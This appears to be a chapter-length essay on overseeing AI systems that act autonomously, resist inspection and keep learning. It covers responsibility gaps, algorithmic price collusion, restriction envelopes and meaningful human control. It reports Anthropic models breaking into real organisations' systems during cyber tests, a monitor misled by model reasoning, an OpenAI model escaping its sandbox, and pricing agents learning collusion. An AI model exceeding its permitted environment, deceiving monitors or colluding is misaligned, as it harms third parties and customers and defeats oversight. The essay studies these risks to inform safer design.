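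Memory in plain language is easier to inspect, but its effects can still be hard to follow. Suppose the server agent has 300 notes. An engineer can read each one and test it by deleting it and replaying past incidents. But two notes that are harmless separately may be harmful together. One might recommend restarts for memory alerts, while another records that a certain alarm is usually false. Testing every pair would take 300 × 299 / 2 = 44,850 sets of replays. She can instead test the whole collection after each addition, which may show that something is wrong but not which notes caused the problem.

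### Learning with autonomy: the responsibility gap

According to Matthias, the manufacturer of a product normally specifies how it will behave, and the operator accepts responsibility for using it on those terms. In his example, we hold someone responsible if she burns down her house while using a candle in the ordinary way, but we hold the manufacturer responsible if the candle explodes. He thinks we can justly hold people responsible only if they had control, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and could choose what to do.

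A machine that learns while working alone upsets this arrangement. Some office towers have lifts that adapt to the building's traffic, typically through neural networks and trial and error. Matthias imagines one stranding an executive for half an hour, so that she misses a meeting and her company loses a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since installation. It also could not have removed all such errors beforehand, because trial-and-error learning requires some. Matthias concludes that in such cases nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible. He calls this the responsibility gap and considers it unrealistic to close it by giving up learning machines.

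Not all of his examples depend on learning after release. One is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. It would raise the same problem even if it had stopped learning, because nobody there is qualified to check its diagnoses. The gap would then come from the program's autonomy and its known limits.

One reply is that people control more than the final action. Matthias concedes that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling adaptive lifts without a proper warning, which weakens his argument more than he allows. The manufacturer couldn't foresee the incident on the 34th floor, but it could foresee that some passengers would wait too long while the lifts experimented. It could have added a fixed rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes, and a person can be held responsible for the decision to leave that rule out.

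*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that autonomous systems don't necessarily create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap isn't necessarily a problem. The second claim is plausible for the lift. Insurance could compensate the company even if nobody deserves blame, and Matthias himself mentions insurance and taxation as ways to share the cost of accidents. The claim is less convincing when someone dies, because compensation doesn't give the family an explanation or oblige anyone to prevent the next death.

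Grote and colleagues accept that adaptive systems reduce everyone's control, including their developers'. They propose matching accountability to control by holding people accountable only for what they can influence and giving them the means to answer for it. On this view, Microsoft should answer for how the server agent takes notes, its customer for the permissions and run mode, and the engineer on call for very little. The theory still needs testing, and it relies on negotiation between parties with unequal power. A large supplier may be able to write a contract that leaves a small customer accountable for things only the supplier can change.

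Matthias has since put more emphasis on power. The Irish Times (2023) reports his view that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

These replies show that designers can narrow the gap by assigning duties before release, but not that every harmful action will have someone who deserves blame for it.

### All three together: programs that kept prices high

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied what happens when programs learn to set prices against each other. In the main experiment, two simulated firms sold similar products that cost 1 per unit to make. In each round, each firm's program chose one of 15 prices. If both firms had considered only the current round, competition would have brought the price to about 1.47. A monopolist that owned both firms would have charged about 1.92.

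The programs used a method called Q-learning, which keeps a table of estimated long-run profits. Each program took account of both prices from the previous round, which gives 15 × 15 = 225 possible situations. With 15 prices to choose from in each, the table had 3,375 entries. After every round, the program updated the entry for the price it had just tried:

*new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit this round + δ × best estimate for the next situation)*

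The learning rate α determines how quickly new experience replaces old, and δ determines how much future profit counts. They were 0.15 and 0.95 in the main experiment. The programs started by choosing prices at random and gradually switched to the price with the highest estimate. After 100,000 rounds about 67% of choices were still random, and after a million about 2%. A session ended when both programs' preferred prices had stayed the same in every situation for 100,000 rounds. The researchers ran 1,000 sessions and measured how far profits had risen from the competitive level towards the monopoly level:

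*profit gain = (actual profit − competitive profit) / (monopoly profit − competitive profit)*

The average gain was 85%. It stayed between 70% and 90% when the researchers varied how fast the programs learned and how much they experimented. It was 64% with three firms and 56% with four. Nobody had told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices.

To find out what kept prices high, the researchers forced one program to cut its price for a single round. The other program cut its price in response, and prices usually recovered within five to seven rounds. In more than 95% of cases, the cut reduced the first program's long-run profit. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to punish price cuts. Economists use this kind of punishment to distinguish collusion from prices that are merely high.

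The researchers could read every number in both tables and knew what each program would do in any situation, but they still found the programs' strategies difficult to describe. The strategies varied from session to session, and averaging them produced no recognisable pattern. A system as simple as a table can therefore be inscrutable even to people who have full access to it.

Requiring a manager to approve each action would not have prevented this harm, because the manager would have no reason to refuse a price of 1.78. Testing one program by itself would not have shown what two of them do together. The harm builds up over thousands of ordinary decisions and falls on customers who had no part in them.

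### How far the pricing results apply to real markets

The programs learned slowly. At one typical setting, a session averaged 850,000 rounds, or about eight years if firms change prices every five minutes. But prices began to rise much earlier, and a firm could do some of the training in a simulation. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* gives another reason for caution.

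This 2024 paper cites work in which Q-learning programs that experimented enough did not keep prices high. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports little evidence that real pricing software uses Q-learning much.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, dispute the explanation for the high prices. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same market and also found high prices, about 67% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price. They then froze the programs and tested them. A forced price rise usually led to the same price war as a forced cut, which is odd if price wars serve to punish cheating. In 89% of pairs, prices returned to the same pattern from every possible starting point. A program could have earned 17.5% more on average by planning the best possible response to its partner. On this account,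 prices stayed high because neither program ever tried the strategies that would have earned more.

They retrained only five pairs under the original rule for ending a session, and for those pairs the possible extra profit fell to 10.4%. Their criticism still makes it doubtful that the programs had learned an effective threat. Whether they had makes little difference to customers, who pay the high price either way, but it matters to regulators. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) warns that tests designed to find punishment can miss high prices that don't depend on it. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) describes how prices can rise without threats.

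Freezing had a large effect when the programs met new partners, but it didn't help when the two programs had trained together. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso paired frozen programs from different sessions, and prices fell from 67% to 13% of the way to the monopoly level. When Calvano and colleagues had re-paired programs that were still learning, the profit gain fell from 85% to about 20%, but then rose again in less than a tenth of the original learning time. So in these simulations, learning after release allowed high prices to return after a change of competitor.

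Evidence from real markets is harder to interpret. *Learning to Charge More* cites a study of petrol stations in which pricing software raised margins only where a station had competitors. This result is consistent with the software weakening competition, but it doesn't show how the software might have done so.

### Language models that set prices

Pricing agents built on language models don't need years of trial and error to reach high prices. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) told such agents in ordinary language to maximise long-run profit. The instructions didn't mention cooperation or retaliation, or that the competitors were computers. Pairs of agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level, and a later version of the paper reports the same result with GPT-5.2.

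Small changes in the wording of the instructions affected the results. One set of instructions repeated that the agent should focus on long-run profit, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought profits close to the monopoly level. A manager could approve either set without suspecting that it would affect what customers pay.

The agents' written reasoning partly explained their pricing. Fish and colleagues rewound some sessions and replaced an agent's reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. The agent then set substantially higher prices, so the concern about price wars was at least part of the cause. No one could learn this much by reading a Q-learning table, but the experiment doesn't explain why the models' training produced that concern.

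In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) used agents built on the open model DeepSeek-R1 to test whether the effect survives when competitors differ, as they usually do in real markets.

| Competitors | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---:|
| Two agents that value long-run profit | 22% |
| One agent that values long-run profit and one that values immediate profit | 10% |
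| Two agents with unequal access to market data | 7% |
| A language-model agent and a frozen Q-learning program | 2% |
| A language-model agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three agents that value long-run profit | 36% |
| Five agents that value long-run profit | 3% |

Variety among the agents generally weakened the effect, but pairing a larger model with a smaller one still produced prices 21% above the competitive level. The larger model tended to lead and the smaller one to follow. Prices were also higher with three competitors than with two, so adding a competitor isn't a reliable remedy. The main lesson for designers is to test a pricing agent against both copies of itself and different systems, and to measure the prices customers would pay.

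Companies have started to use such systems. Keppo and colleagues mention Delta Air Lines' announcement that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares, though this isn't evidence of collusion. According to *Learning to Charge More*, high prices set by autonomous programs that never communicate are generally lawful. Customers can therefore lose money without anyone breaking the law. However, Fish and colleagues quote Daniel Glad of the US Justice Department, who warned companies that "'The model did it' is not compliance," so officials may still expect companies to understand their software.

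### The eight combinations

If each property is either low or high, there are eight combinations. Systems that are easy to understand are often simple software rather than AI, so some of the examples below are not AI.

| Autonomy | Inscrutability | Learning after release | Example | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Low | A rule-based system that advises mechanics on motor faults | Read the rules, correct them, or ignore the advice |
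| Low | Low | High | A browser's address bar that suggests pages from the user's history | Ignore a suggestion or delete the entry behind it |
| Low | High | Low | The frozen mammogram reader, used as a reading aid | Overrule a score and rely on trials of the same version |
| Low | High | High | The server agent in Review mode | Check its evidence, refuse a repair and delete a bad note |
| High | Low | Low | Knight Capital's router | Test the code beforehand and connect an automatic limit |
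| High | Low | High | A learning thermostat that displays its schedule | Edit the schedule or change the temperature by hand |
| High | High | Low | Uber's test car | Test each version and restrict where it drives; a safety driver may have only seconds to act |
| High | High | High | The server agent in Autonomous mode | Block commands automatically, restore an earlier memory and undo some repairs |

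The number of "highs" in a system's row doesn't show how dangerous the system is. Knight's router had only one, yet it did far more damage than Matthias's adaptive lifts, which have all three but rarely cause anything worse than a delay. Much of the difference comes from how far each system's effects reach and how much is at stake.

The ways people can protect themselves change down the table. They can reject a bad output when autonomy is low, but when it is high they depend more on work done beforehand and on repairs afterwards. If the system is also inscrutable and keeps learning, the work done beforehand becomes less reliable, so limits on the damage matter more. A customer can move the server agent from the fourth row to the last by changing one setting.

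### Comparing designs of the server agent

A calculation with illustrative numbers shows how the properties multiply one another's effects. Suppose the server agent attempts 10,000 actions a month and 1 in 1,000 is dangerous, which makes ten dangerous actions. Anthropic's experiment supplies the catch rates, 13.6% for people and 89.0% for the automated check. The number that do lasting harm is then:

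*actions × dangerous share × (1 − catch rate) × share that nobody can undo*

Suppose also that learning triples the dangerous share, and that nobody notices because people can't tell from the agent's notes how its behaviour will change. People can undo none of the agent's actions in the first three designs below and nine in ten in the last two.

| Design | Dangerous actions attempted per month | Not caught | Lasting harm |
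|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Frozen agent, a person approves each action | 10 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| Frozen agent, automated check | 10 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Learning agent, automated check | 30 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| Learning agent, automated check, most actions reversible | 30 | 3.3 | 0.33 |
| Frozen agent, automated check, most actions reversible | 10 | 1.1 | 0.11 |

With these numbers, making actions reversible reduces lasting harm more than freezing the agent does. The learning agent with reversible actions does less lasting harm than the frozen agent without them, even though it attempts three times as many dangerous actions. Doing both reduces the harm further. But 0.33 incidents a month is about four a year, and if the incidents are independent, the chance of at least one in a year is about 98%.

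The result depends above all on the catch rate staying the same as the agent changes. Anthropic measured 89.0% on a particular set of commands, but an agent that learns may start to issue different kinds of dangerous commands. It might even learn which forms of a command the check allows. If the catch rate fell below two-thirds, more dangerous actions would get through than the ten from a frozen agent with no check. At 60%, for example, 12 of the 30 would get through. The company therefore needs to measure the catch rate again after the agent learns, using new planted errors that reflect its current behaviour.

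The tripling is an invented figure, and the true effect could be much smaller or larger. In Zhao and colleagues' web tasks, memories of harmless work multiplied the share of harmful requests that agents carried out by 1.2 to 1.4. In Shao and colleagues' coding experiment, the share that produced harmful code rose more than thirtyfold. Both studies tested agents on harmful requests, so neither measures how often an agent would do something dangerous during ordinary work. Learning could also reduce the dangerous share, for example by teaching the agent which servers it must never restart.

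The figure for reversible actions assumes that someone notices the damage in time. If people notice only half of the reversible mistakes in time, they undo 45% of the actions that get through instead of 90%, and the learning agent causes about 1.8 lasting harms a month instead of 0.33. The calculation also assumes that the check misses reversible and irreversible actions equally often. If it mostly misses irreversible ones, being able to undo the others won't help much.

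Safety measures also have drawbacks that the table leaves out. An earlier version of the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of acceptable actions in real use, which would be about 40 a month here. Spending ten seconds on each of the 10,000 actions would take a person almost 28 hours a month.

Finally, the table counts every lasting harm equally, whether the agent sends a customer one confusing email or deletes the only copy of a database. A company should estimate the harm from the agent's worst possible actions separately, because a single mistake could close the business even if the monthly average is low.

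## Limiting what a system can reach when it cannot be understood

A company can rule out some of its server agent's worst actions without understanding the agent. If the agent's account has no permission to delete databases, a bad lesson or a misread alert can't lead it to delete one, as long as the permission system works. The same approach suits other opaque systems. Designers can place an envelope of restrictions around a system's inputs, tasks, surroundings and outputs, so that not understanding it does less harm.

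### From factory robots to opaque software

An industrial robot's work envelope is the space its arm or tool can reach. Factories often mark this space with stripes on the floor and keep people out, so the robot doesn't need to recognise them.

In *Sociotechnical Envelopment of Artificial Intelligence*, Asatiani, Malo and colleagues (2021) use W. Ross Ashby's principle of requisite variety to explain why this works. On their reading, a robot's control logic needs more possible states than its surroundings have. Otherwise the robot will meet situations it can't tell apart and handle some of them wrongly. Engineers can make the robot cleverer or simplify its surroundings, as the striped floor does.

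In 2011 the philosopher Luciano Floridi used the idea to explain why some everyday machines succeed. A dishwasher works well because its makers put a simple mechanism in a closed box designed for it. A humanoid robot washing dishes by hand would have to tell a plate from a tablet computer and identify which pans an abrasive brush would ruin.

In *AI and the path to envelopment*, Robbins (2019) turns Floridi's explanation of success into a test of whether a machine is acceptable to use. People may use a machine whose reasoning they can't follow if they know enough about the rest of it to contain the harm it could do. If they lack that knowledge, or if the necessary envelope is too expensive or impractical to build, Robbins thinks they shouldn't use the machine.

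An envelope can also harm people outside it. A complete one for driverless cars would require machine-readable signals in the roads and a ban on pedestrians, cyclists and human drivers. People who couldn't afford a new car might have to use neglected roads while the money went to roads for driverless cars. Robbins therefore wants people to know what envelope a machine needs before the machine is released, so that they can reject the envelope too.

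### What people need to know about an opaque system

Robbins lists five things that people should know even if a system's reasoning stays hidden:

- *Training data.* A skin-cancer detector that learned mostly from images of fair skin does poorly on darker skin.
- *Boundaries*, meaning the situations the system will meet. A robot vacuum cleaner meets one floor of a home, but a robot that guides blind people outdoors could meet almost anything.
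- *Inputs.* The skin-cancer detector receives one picture, while a driverless car combines data from many sensors.
- *Function.* The purpose has to be precise enough for someone to test whether the system achieves it.
- *Outputs*, meaning everything the system can do. A car's function is to get from A to B, but its outputs include every swerve and its top speed.

Strict limits on one aspect of a system can make up for loose limits on another. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, would still only produce a legal move even if it received live video from security cameras all over the world. A machine with swinging hammers is acceptable in a sealed arena, even if nobody knows what sets the hammers off.

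Robbins gives the example of software that listens to emergency calls and reports whether the caller's voice suggests a cardiac arrest. A false alarm may send an ambulance to someone who doesn't need it. Robbins argues that if the software misses a cardiac arrest, the result is the same as if the operator had taken the call without it. But that holds only if the operator ignores a negative result. An operator who trusts the software may ask fewer questions after it reports no cardiac arrest, which is the error of omission that automation bias produces. A designer therefore has to find out how people react to a system's outputs, as well as what those outputs are.

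Robbins doesn't claim that an envelope makes every use acceptable, since the machine may perform its task badly or the task may be one that no machine should do. A loan model, for example, can have a few well-defined inputs and only two outputs. This envelope limits unexpected behaviour but doesn't explain a refusal, and Robbins holds that a refused applicant deserves an explanation.

### Envelopes at the Danish Business Authority

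Asatiani and colleagues studied the Danish Business Authority, a public body that had arrived at similar methods without drawing on this literature. The Authority has about 700 employees and keeps a register of roughly 809,000 companies, which file about 292,000 annual statements a year. Its Machine Learning Lab, founded in 2017, builds models that help staff check documents and look for fraud. The researchers examined eight projects, mainly through interviews and observation.

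One neural network checks whether a company's founding document is signed. An outside evaluator gave it a picture of a wooden toy animal, and it classified the picture as a signed document. It had been trained only on documents, so its answer to anything else was unpredictable. The lab added a filter that rejects images of anything other than a document, instead of trying to teach the network about toys.

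| Envelope | What the authority did | What this allowed | What staff gave up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundary | Filtered out unsuitable images and split large tasks among small, loosely connected models | Opaque models for narrow jobs, with failures that stay local | The simplicity of one large system |
| Training data | Chose the data and retrained models only at intervals | Control over what each model learns | Learning from new cases between retrainings, and case workers' time |
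| Input | Rotated poor photographs of identity documents until the reading software gave a more reliable result | Use of outside software that was sensitive to the angle of a photograph | Time spent on repeated adjustments |
| Output | Had models give probabilities and left decisions to case workers | Neural networks wherever a person can easily check the answer | Decisions without human review |

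The researchers saw no discussion of limits on the models' function, Robbins's remaining item, probably because the law already fixed the purpose of each process.

The output envelope works best for signatures. If a company asks why the authority rejected its document, a case worker can look at the page and answer that nobody signed it, without knowing how the network reached its result. Another model estimates whether a newly registered company is likely to commit fraud, which nobody can confirm at a glance. The authority passes harder cases to experts, and for some models case workers can adjust the threshold or "mute" the model if it isn't useful. These controls help, but the final safeguard is still a person who may trust the model too much.

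Periodic retraining has a drawback here because fraud changes. One case worker recalled a group of bakeries that had committed a lot of fraud years earlier. Looking for bakeries no longer made sense, since the same businesses had moved on to selling flowers or making computers. A model trained on the old cases would keep flagging bakeries until somebody retrained it. But a case worker who took part in the retraining sessions said that seeing how training changed the output had improved his understanding of the model.

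The study shows that a working organisation can build envelopes and that they widened the authority's choice of models. It doesn't show how much harm they prevented, because the researchers didn't compare error rates with and without envelopes or follow the long-term effects. The authority also funded half of one researcher's doctoral work. Asatiani and colleagues advise organisations to look hard for an accurate model that people can understand before putting an envelope around one they can't.

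### Reach and autonomy as separate settings

The Danish models could only produce a label, a probability or a piece of text, so their outputs were easy to list. An AI agent's outputs depend on its reach, meaning its tools and permissions. Feng and colleagues had already separated reach from autonomy. Safin and Balta add a five-level scale for reach, which they call "agency", alongside the scale for autonomy.

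| Level of reach | What the agent can do |
|---|---|
| 1 | Reason about the text it receives, without tools |
| 2 | Use safe local tools, such as a checker for missing fields in a form |
| 3 | Read outside sources but change nothing |
| 4 | Make changes that are cheap to undo, such as drafts |
| 5 | Make changes that are costly to undo, such as payments |

They contrast two useful positions. An "Autonomous Monitor", such as the unattended scanner of new legislation, has high autonomy but stays at level 3. A "Supertool", such as the agent that updates official records only on request, can reach level 5 but has low autonomy.

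The monitor can't corrupt a record, but it can miss an important law, and the people who rely on it may not notice. Read-only access can also leak information, because an agent fetches a web page by sending a request, which can contain text from a confidential file. To make an agent truly read-only, a designer has to restrict where it can send requests as well as what it can edit. The Supertool can do much more damage in one step, and it relies on a person to recognise a bad step. Anthropic's testers approved most of the dangerous commands they saw, so a powerful tool needs other limits as well as an approval button.

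Safin and Balta describe three ways to limit what an agent can reach. The simplest is to remove a tool. If the agent needs the tool, a designer can "fence" it by limiting which targets it can address or which values it accepts. The tool enforces the fence, so it rejects a forbidden request whatever led the model to make it. The third way, write staging, saves a change as a draft until someone commits it.

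In one of Safin and Balta's worked examples, a public body uses an agent to sort incoming documents and email each one to the responsible department. At first an expert confirmed every email, but as the sorting became more accurate, experts reviewed only the items classified with low confidence. Safin and Balta rate the emails as reversible, partly because a recipient can notice a mistake and correct it. That rating is reasonable for a misdirected receipt but too generous for a medical letter, because the wrong department has already read the letter by the time it forwards it to the right one.

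### An envelope for the server agent

Robbins's list shows why the mammogram reader is much easier to contain than the server agent.

| What people need to know | Mammogram reader | Server agent |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | More than 200,000 mammograms, though the details are secret | Too broad to describe fully, plus notes from the customer's own incidents |
| Boundaries | Screening clinics | The customer's servers, which change every week |
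| Inputs | X-ray images of breasts | Alerts, logs, notes and messages with almost any content |
| Function | Score examinations and mark suspicious regions | Keep services running |
| Outputs | A score and marks on a screen | Any action that its tools and permissions allow |

The company can do little about the first row and not much about the third, because an agent that diagnoses faults has to read whatever the logs contain. It can control the last row. It could sensibly divide the work between two agents with separate accounts. The first runs all night without approval, reads logs and measurements, and writes a diagnosis. The second can restart applications and change settings, but only when an engineer triggers it.

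If the company wants some repairs to happen while everyone is asleep, it can fence the restart tool. Suppose the tool accepts only the names of 12 applications and allows each of them two restarts a night. Microsoft's sample proposal warns that a restart may interrupt service for up to 60 seconds. The longest total interruption is then:

*12 applications × 2 restarts × 60 seconds = 24 minutes*

No single application would be down for more than two minutes. This limit doesn't depend on why the agent restarts anything, so it holds even if every restart is a mistake. It also holds after the agent learns, when earlier tests of its judgement may no longer apply. The calculation assumes that every application comes back properly, and it leaves out unsaved orders. The company would need to test those risks separately and take any application that fails off the list. Another drawback is that an application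 that needs a third restart has to wait for an engineer.

### General agents in open surroundings

Envelopes work worst for general agents, which are valuable because they can handle tasks and situations that nobody listed beforehand. Robbins accepts that the five requirements would rule out general AI, since it would have many tasks, varied outputs and unlimited inputs. In 2019 this seemed a small loss, and Robbins wrote that such systems were not even on the horizon. Companies now use general-purpose agents every day, and a strict reading of the requirements would exclude many of these products.

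In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) see a similar difficulty in the EU AI Act, which tacitly assumes that people can set meaningful limits on a system when they deploy it.

One of their examples is a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run a small office shop. Claude had to choose stock, set prices and make a profit, but it sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. A later version did much better at Anthropic, but at the offices of the *Wall Street Journal* it lost more than $1,000, gave away a games console and ordered live fish. These models are old by now, but a newer model running a shop would work in the same open environment, where any customer can say anything.

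The owner could build a partial envelope with a spending cap, a list of permitted products and a minimum price for each. This would have stopped the fish and the free console. But a fixed list would also stop the agent from finding an unusual drink that employees wanted, one of the things it did well. A spending cap leaves the agent more flexibility because it limits the loss without specifying what the agent may buy. For general agents, limits on total damage are often more practical than a complete list of permitted behaviour.

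### Anthropic's cybersecurity tests

A fence around a factory robot only has to stand beyond the arm's reach, because the robot doesn't look for a gap. But an agent that can't finish its task may try other routes, and some of them may lead outside the envelope.

In 2026 Anthropic discovered that, during tests of its models' hacking ability, some models had reached real organisations' systems over the internet and broken into them. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), each test set a model the task of retrieving a hidden piece of information from a fictional target. The models ran without some of the usual safeguards because the aim was to measure what they could do. The main protection was a simulated environment that was supposed to have no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner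 that built the tests, the environment did have access, and neither company noticed.

Anthropic found three such incidents when it reviewed 141,006 test runs, and later found a fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts revealed no others of similar severity. The incidents were rare among the runs reviewed, but the earliest happened in January and nobody at Anthropic knew of any until July.

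Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. The instructions made the problem worse by falsely telling the models that they had no internet access and by not stating which systems were off limits. A model that came across a real website therefore had some reason to think the site was part of the exercise.

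Anthropic at first considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, but changed its view in September. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) concludes that the models reasoned in a biased way, explaining away evidence that the systems were real, and acted recklessly, continuing the task when this could do harm. The company had relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs. Researchers replayed parts of the most serious run with clearer signs that the surroundings were real. The model, Claude Mythos 5, acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly carried on, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

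Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task. The company was assessing its own models, but it has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, broad access for a separate investigation.

Anthropic believes that the incidents would not have happened if the environments had been isolated as planned. This supports using envelopes, but it also shows that a designer has to check the actual limit, not just its description. Isolation can fail even when it is configured correctly. Some OpenAI models escaped a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw, and Anthropic began its review after OpenAI disclosed this.

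A second layer helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the first. Anthropic tested whether one of its monitors that review transcripts afterwards would have caught the Mythos 5 incident. It flagged only about 1% of the model's actions, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat everything as simulated. When researchers removed the reasoning, it flagged about half. In OpenAI's earlier experiment, by contrast, reading a model's reasoning had helped to expose cheating. A designer can therefore run one monitor with the reasoning and another without it.

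Newer models seem to respect limits more often. Anthropic built simulated tasks that a model could complete only by probing or crossing the boundary of its environment. Mythos 5 attempted this in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. These figures may not carry over to real use because the tasks were simulated. But they suggest that how strong an envelope a company needs depends partly on the model inside it, so a company has reason to test its envelope again when it changes models.

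Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm the isolation before every evaluation and to check that each task has a solution within the permitted limits. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", and to run a monitor that can end a test in progress. A company can adapt these steps for its server agent. Before switching on Autonomous mode, an engineer can log in with the agent's account and try to restart an application that isn't on the list, read a customer file and connect to an outside website. If any attempt succeeds, the company has found a gap without having to predict how the agent might use it.

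## Judging which combinations are acceptable

Even if a company plants errors, tests its agent's limits and saves a copy of the agent's memory every night, it still has to decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. Researchers disagree about how to decide. Some would rule out certain systems, while others would accept many kinds of system as long as the right people understand them and are accountable for what the systems do.

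### Refusing to build fully autonomous agents

*Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) ranks agents by how much of a program the model controls. At the lowest level, the model affects only what the program displays. At successively higher levels, the model chooses between branches of the program, picks tools and their inputs, and decides what to do next and when to stop. At the top level, it writes and runs new code beyond limits that people set in advance. Only this level counts as fully autonomous, so the server agent in Autonomous mode doesn't qualify if it can use only the tools its developers gave it.

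The case against the top level is that developers lose the ability to restrict what an agent does. As long as they write every function the agent can call, they can block a dangerous one, such as one that sends data to outsiders. An agent that writes its own functions can create a breach the developers did not foresee. Mitchell and colleagues examined 14 values and found that risks to privacy, safety and security grow as people hand over control. They accept that more autonomy can also make an agent more helpful, but think partial human control offers a better balance.

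A nuclear false alarm in 1980 shows the value of an independent check before an irreversible step. American computers showed more than 2,000 Soviet missiles heading for North America, and bomber crews rushed to their stations. The alarm ended only when people compared the warning with data from other warning systems. The case is weaker evidence for human control in general, because the people relied on other machines and had enough time to consult them.

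A critic could point out that programming agents now routinely write and run new code, usually without doing much harm. On this view, what an agent can affect matters more than who wrote the code. An agent that can write any program inside a sealed computer may be harmless, while one with a single ready-made tool for deleting databases is not. Mitchell and colleagues could reply that their definition covers only code that goes beyond preset limits, so the agent in the sealed computer isn't fully autonomous. But that reply depends on the limits holding, and OpenAI's long-running model found a way out of its sandbox in only an hour. Their position is most convincing as a narrower rule that nobody should release an agent able to change or get around its own limits.

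Some researchers hope that a fully autonomous general intelligence would help with climate change and hunger, or make up for human irrationality. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control over such a system too. These benefits don't obviously require a system that nobody can stop.

### Keeping the knowledge and removing the goals

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) discuss future agents that match or outperform people at almost everything. They think that losing control of an AI requires intelligence, the ability to act in the world (which resembles reach), and goal-directedness, meaning that the system prefers some outcomes to others. A chess program is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing, but a weather model that only estimates the chance of rain has no preference about the weather. They argue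 that removing any one of the three would prevent most ways of losing control.

They propose a "Scientist AI" that keeps the intelligence, has no goals and can only answer questions with probabilities. One part, the world model, suggests theories that could explain the data. Another part, the inference machine, combines what the theories imply, giving more weight to the plausible ones:

*probability of an answer = sum over all theories of (plausibility of the theory × probability of the answer if that theory is true)*

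Suppose an engineer asks whether a restart will keep memory use down until morning. The system might consider a slow leak 70% likely, heavy traffic 20% and a faulty sensor 10%. If the chance that a restart would work is 95%, 30% and 0% in those cases, the answer is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0, or 72.5%. The engineer can look at the theories behind the number and decide for herself. Each question has one correct probability given the data, so a perfectly trained system would have no freedom to choose an answer that steers her. A real neural network would only approximate that ideal.

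Bengio and colleagues describe how a user could defeat their design. The user could keep asking what an agent would do to reach a certain goal and have another program carry out each answer. Together, the two programs would have a goal and the ability to act. As a defence, they propose using a second copy of the Scientist AI to estimate the chance of harm from each question or answer and block anything above a threshold. The guard has to be at least as capable as the system it guards, and they add that no technical measure will be enough without laws and treaties.

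A threshold for single actions can also let a lot of harm through. If the guard blocks every action with at least a 1% chance of harm, an agent could still take 10,000 actions with a 0.9% chance each, and about 90 of them would do harm. A company would have to cap the total risk as well.

Bengio and colleagues proposed the Scientist AI as a research plan, so its safety had yet to be demonstrated. It suits work valued mainly for the knowledge it produces, such as medical research, but it suits the server company less well because a person or another system would still have to perform the restart at 3:47 a.m.

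### Control without constant supervision

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, argue that people can control a machine without watching it, and can fail to control one they are operating, for example if they press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. The term "meaningful human control" comes from the debate about autonomous weapons, and they extend it to other systems, such as driverless cars. They set two conditions, which they consider necessary but not sufficient for a system to be morally good.

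Under the *tracking* condition, a system must respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and its behaviour should differ if the facts or reasons were different. One example is an image classifier that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but had learned to look for snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have called a husky in the snow a wolf, so it was tracking the wrong thing even when its answers were right.

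The *tracing* condition requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to be in a position to understand both what the system can do and that others may rightly hold that person responsible for its effects. Suppose a weapon's programmers know its limits but think only the commander is responsible for its effects, while the commander accepts responsibility but overestimates what the weapon can do. This case fails the condition because no single person has both kinds of understanding.

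The two conditions allow a lot of autonomy. A driverless car that can't deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful control if the city gives it a separate lane. The conditions also allow some inscrutability, since a system can respond to the right reasons even if nobody can follow its calculations.

Learning makes both conditions harder to satisfy over time. Suppose the server agent must never restart the payroll application on pay day. An engineer can test whether it tracks this reason by giving it the same memory alert on pay day and on an ordinary day. If it waits on pay day and proposes a restart on the other day, it is responding to the reason. A month later, the agent has stored 40 lessons about restarts that worked, none of them from a pay day, and it may propose a restart on both days. The earlier test result applies only to the lessons the agent had stored at the time.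 The simulated customer-service agent that began granting unreasonable refunds had similarly come to track customers' ratings instead of the reasons for giving a refund, much as the classifier tracked snow.

Tracing can fail without anyone noticing. An engineer who approved an agent in January may no longer understand what it can do by June, although her name is still on the form. She can understand what the agent has learned since then if its lessons are in plain language and her employer gives her time to read them, but perhaps nobody can if the agent has learned through changes to its weights.

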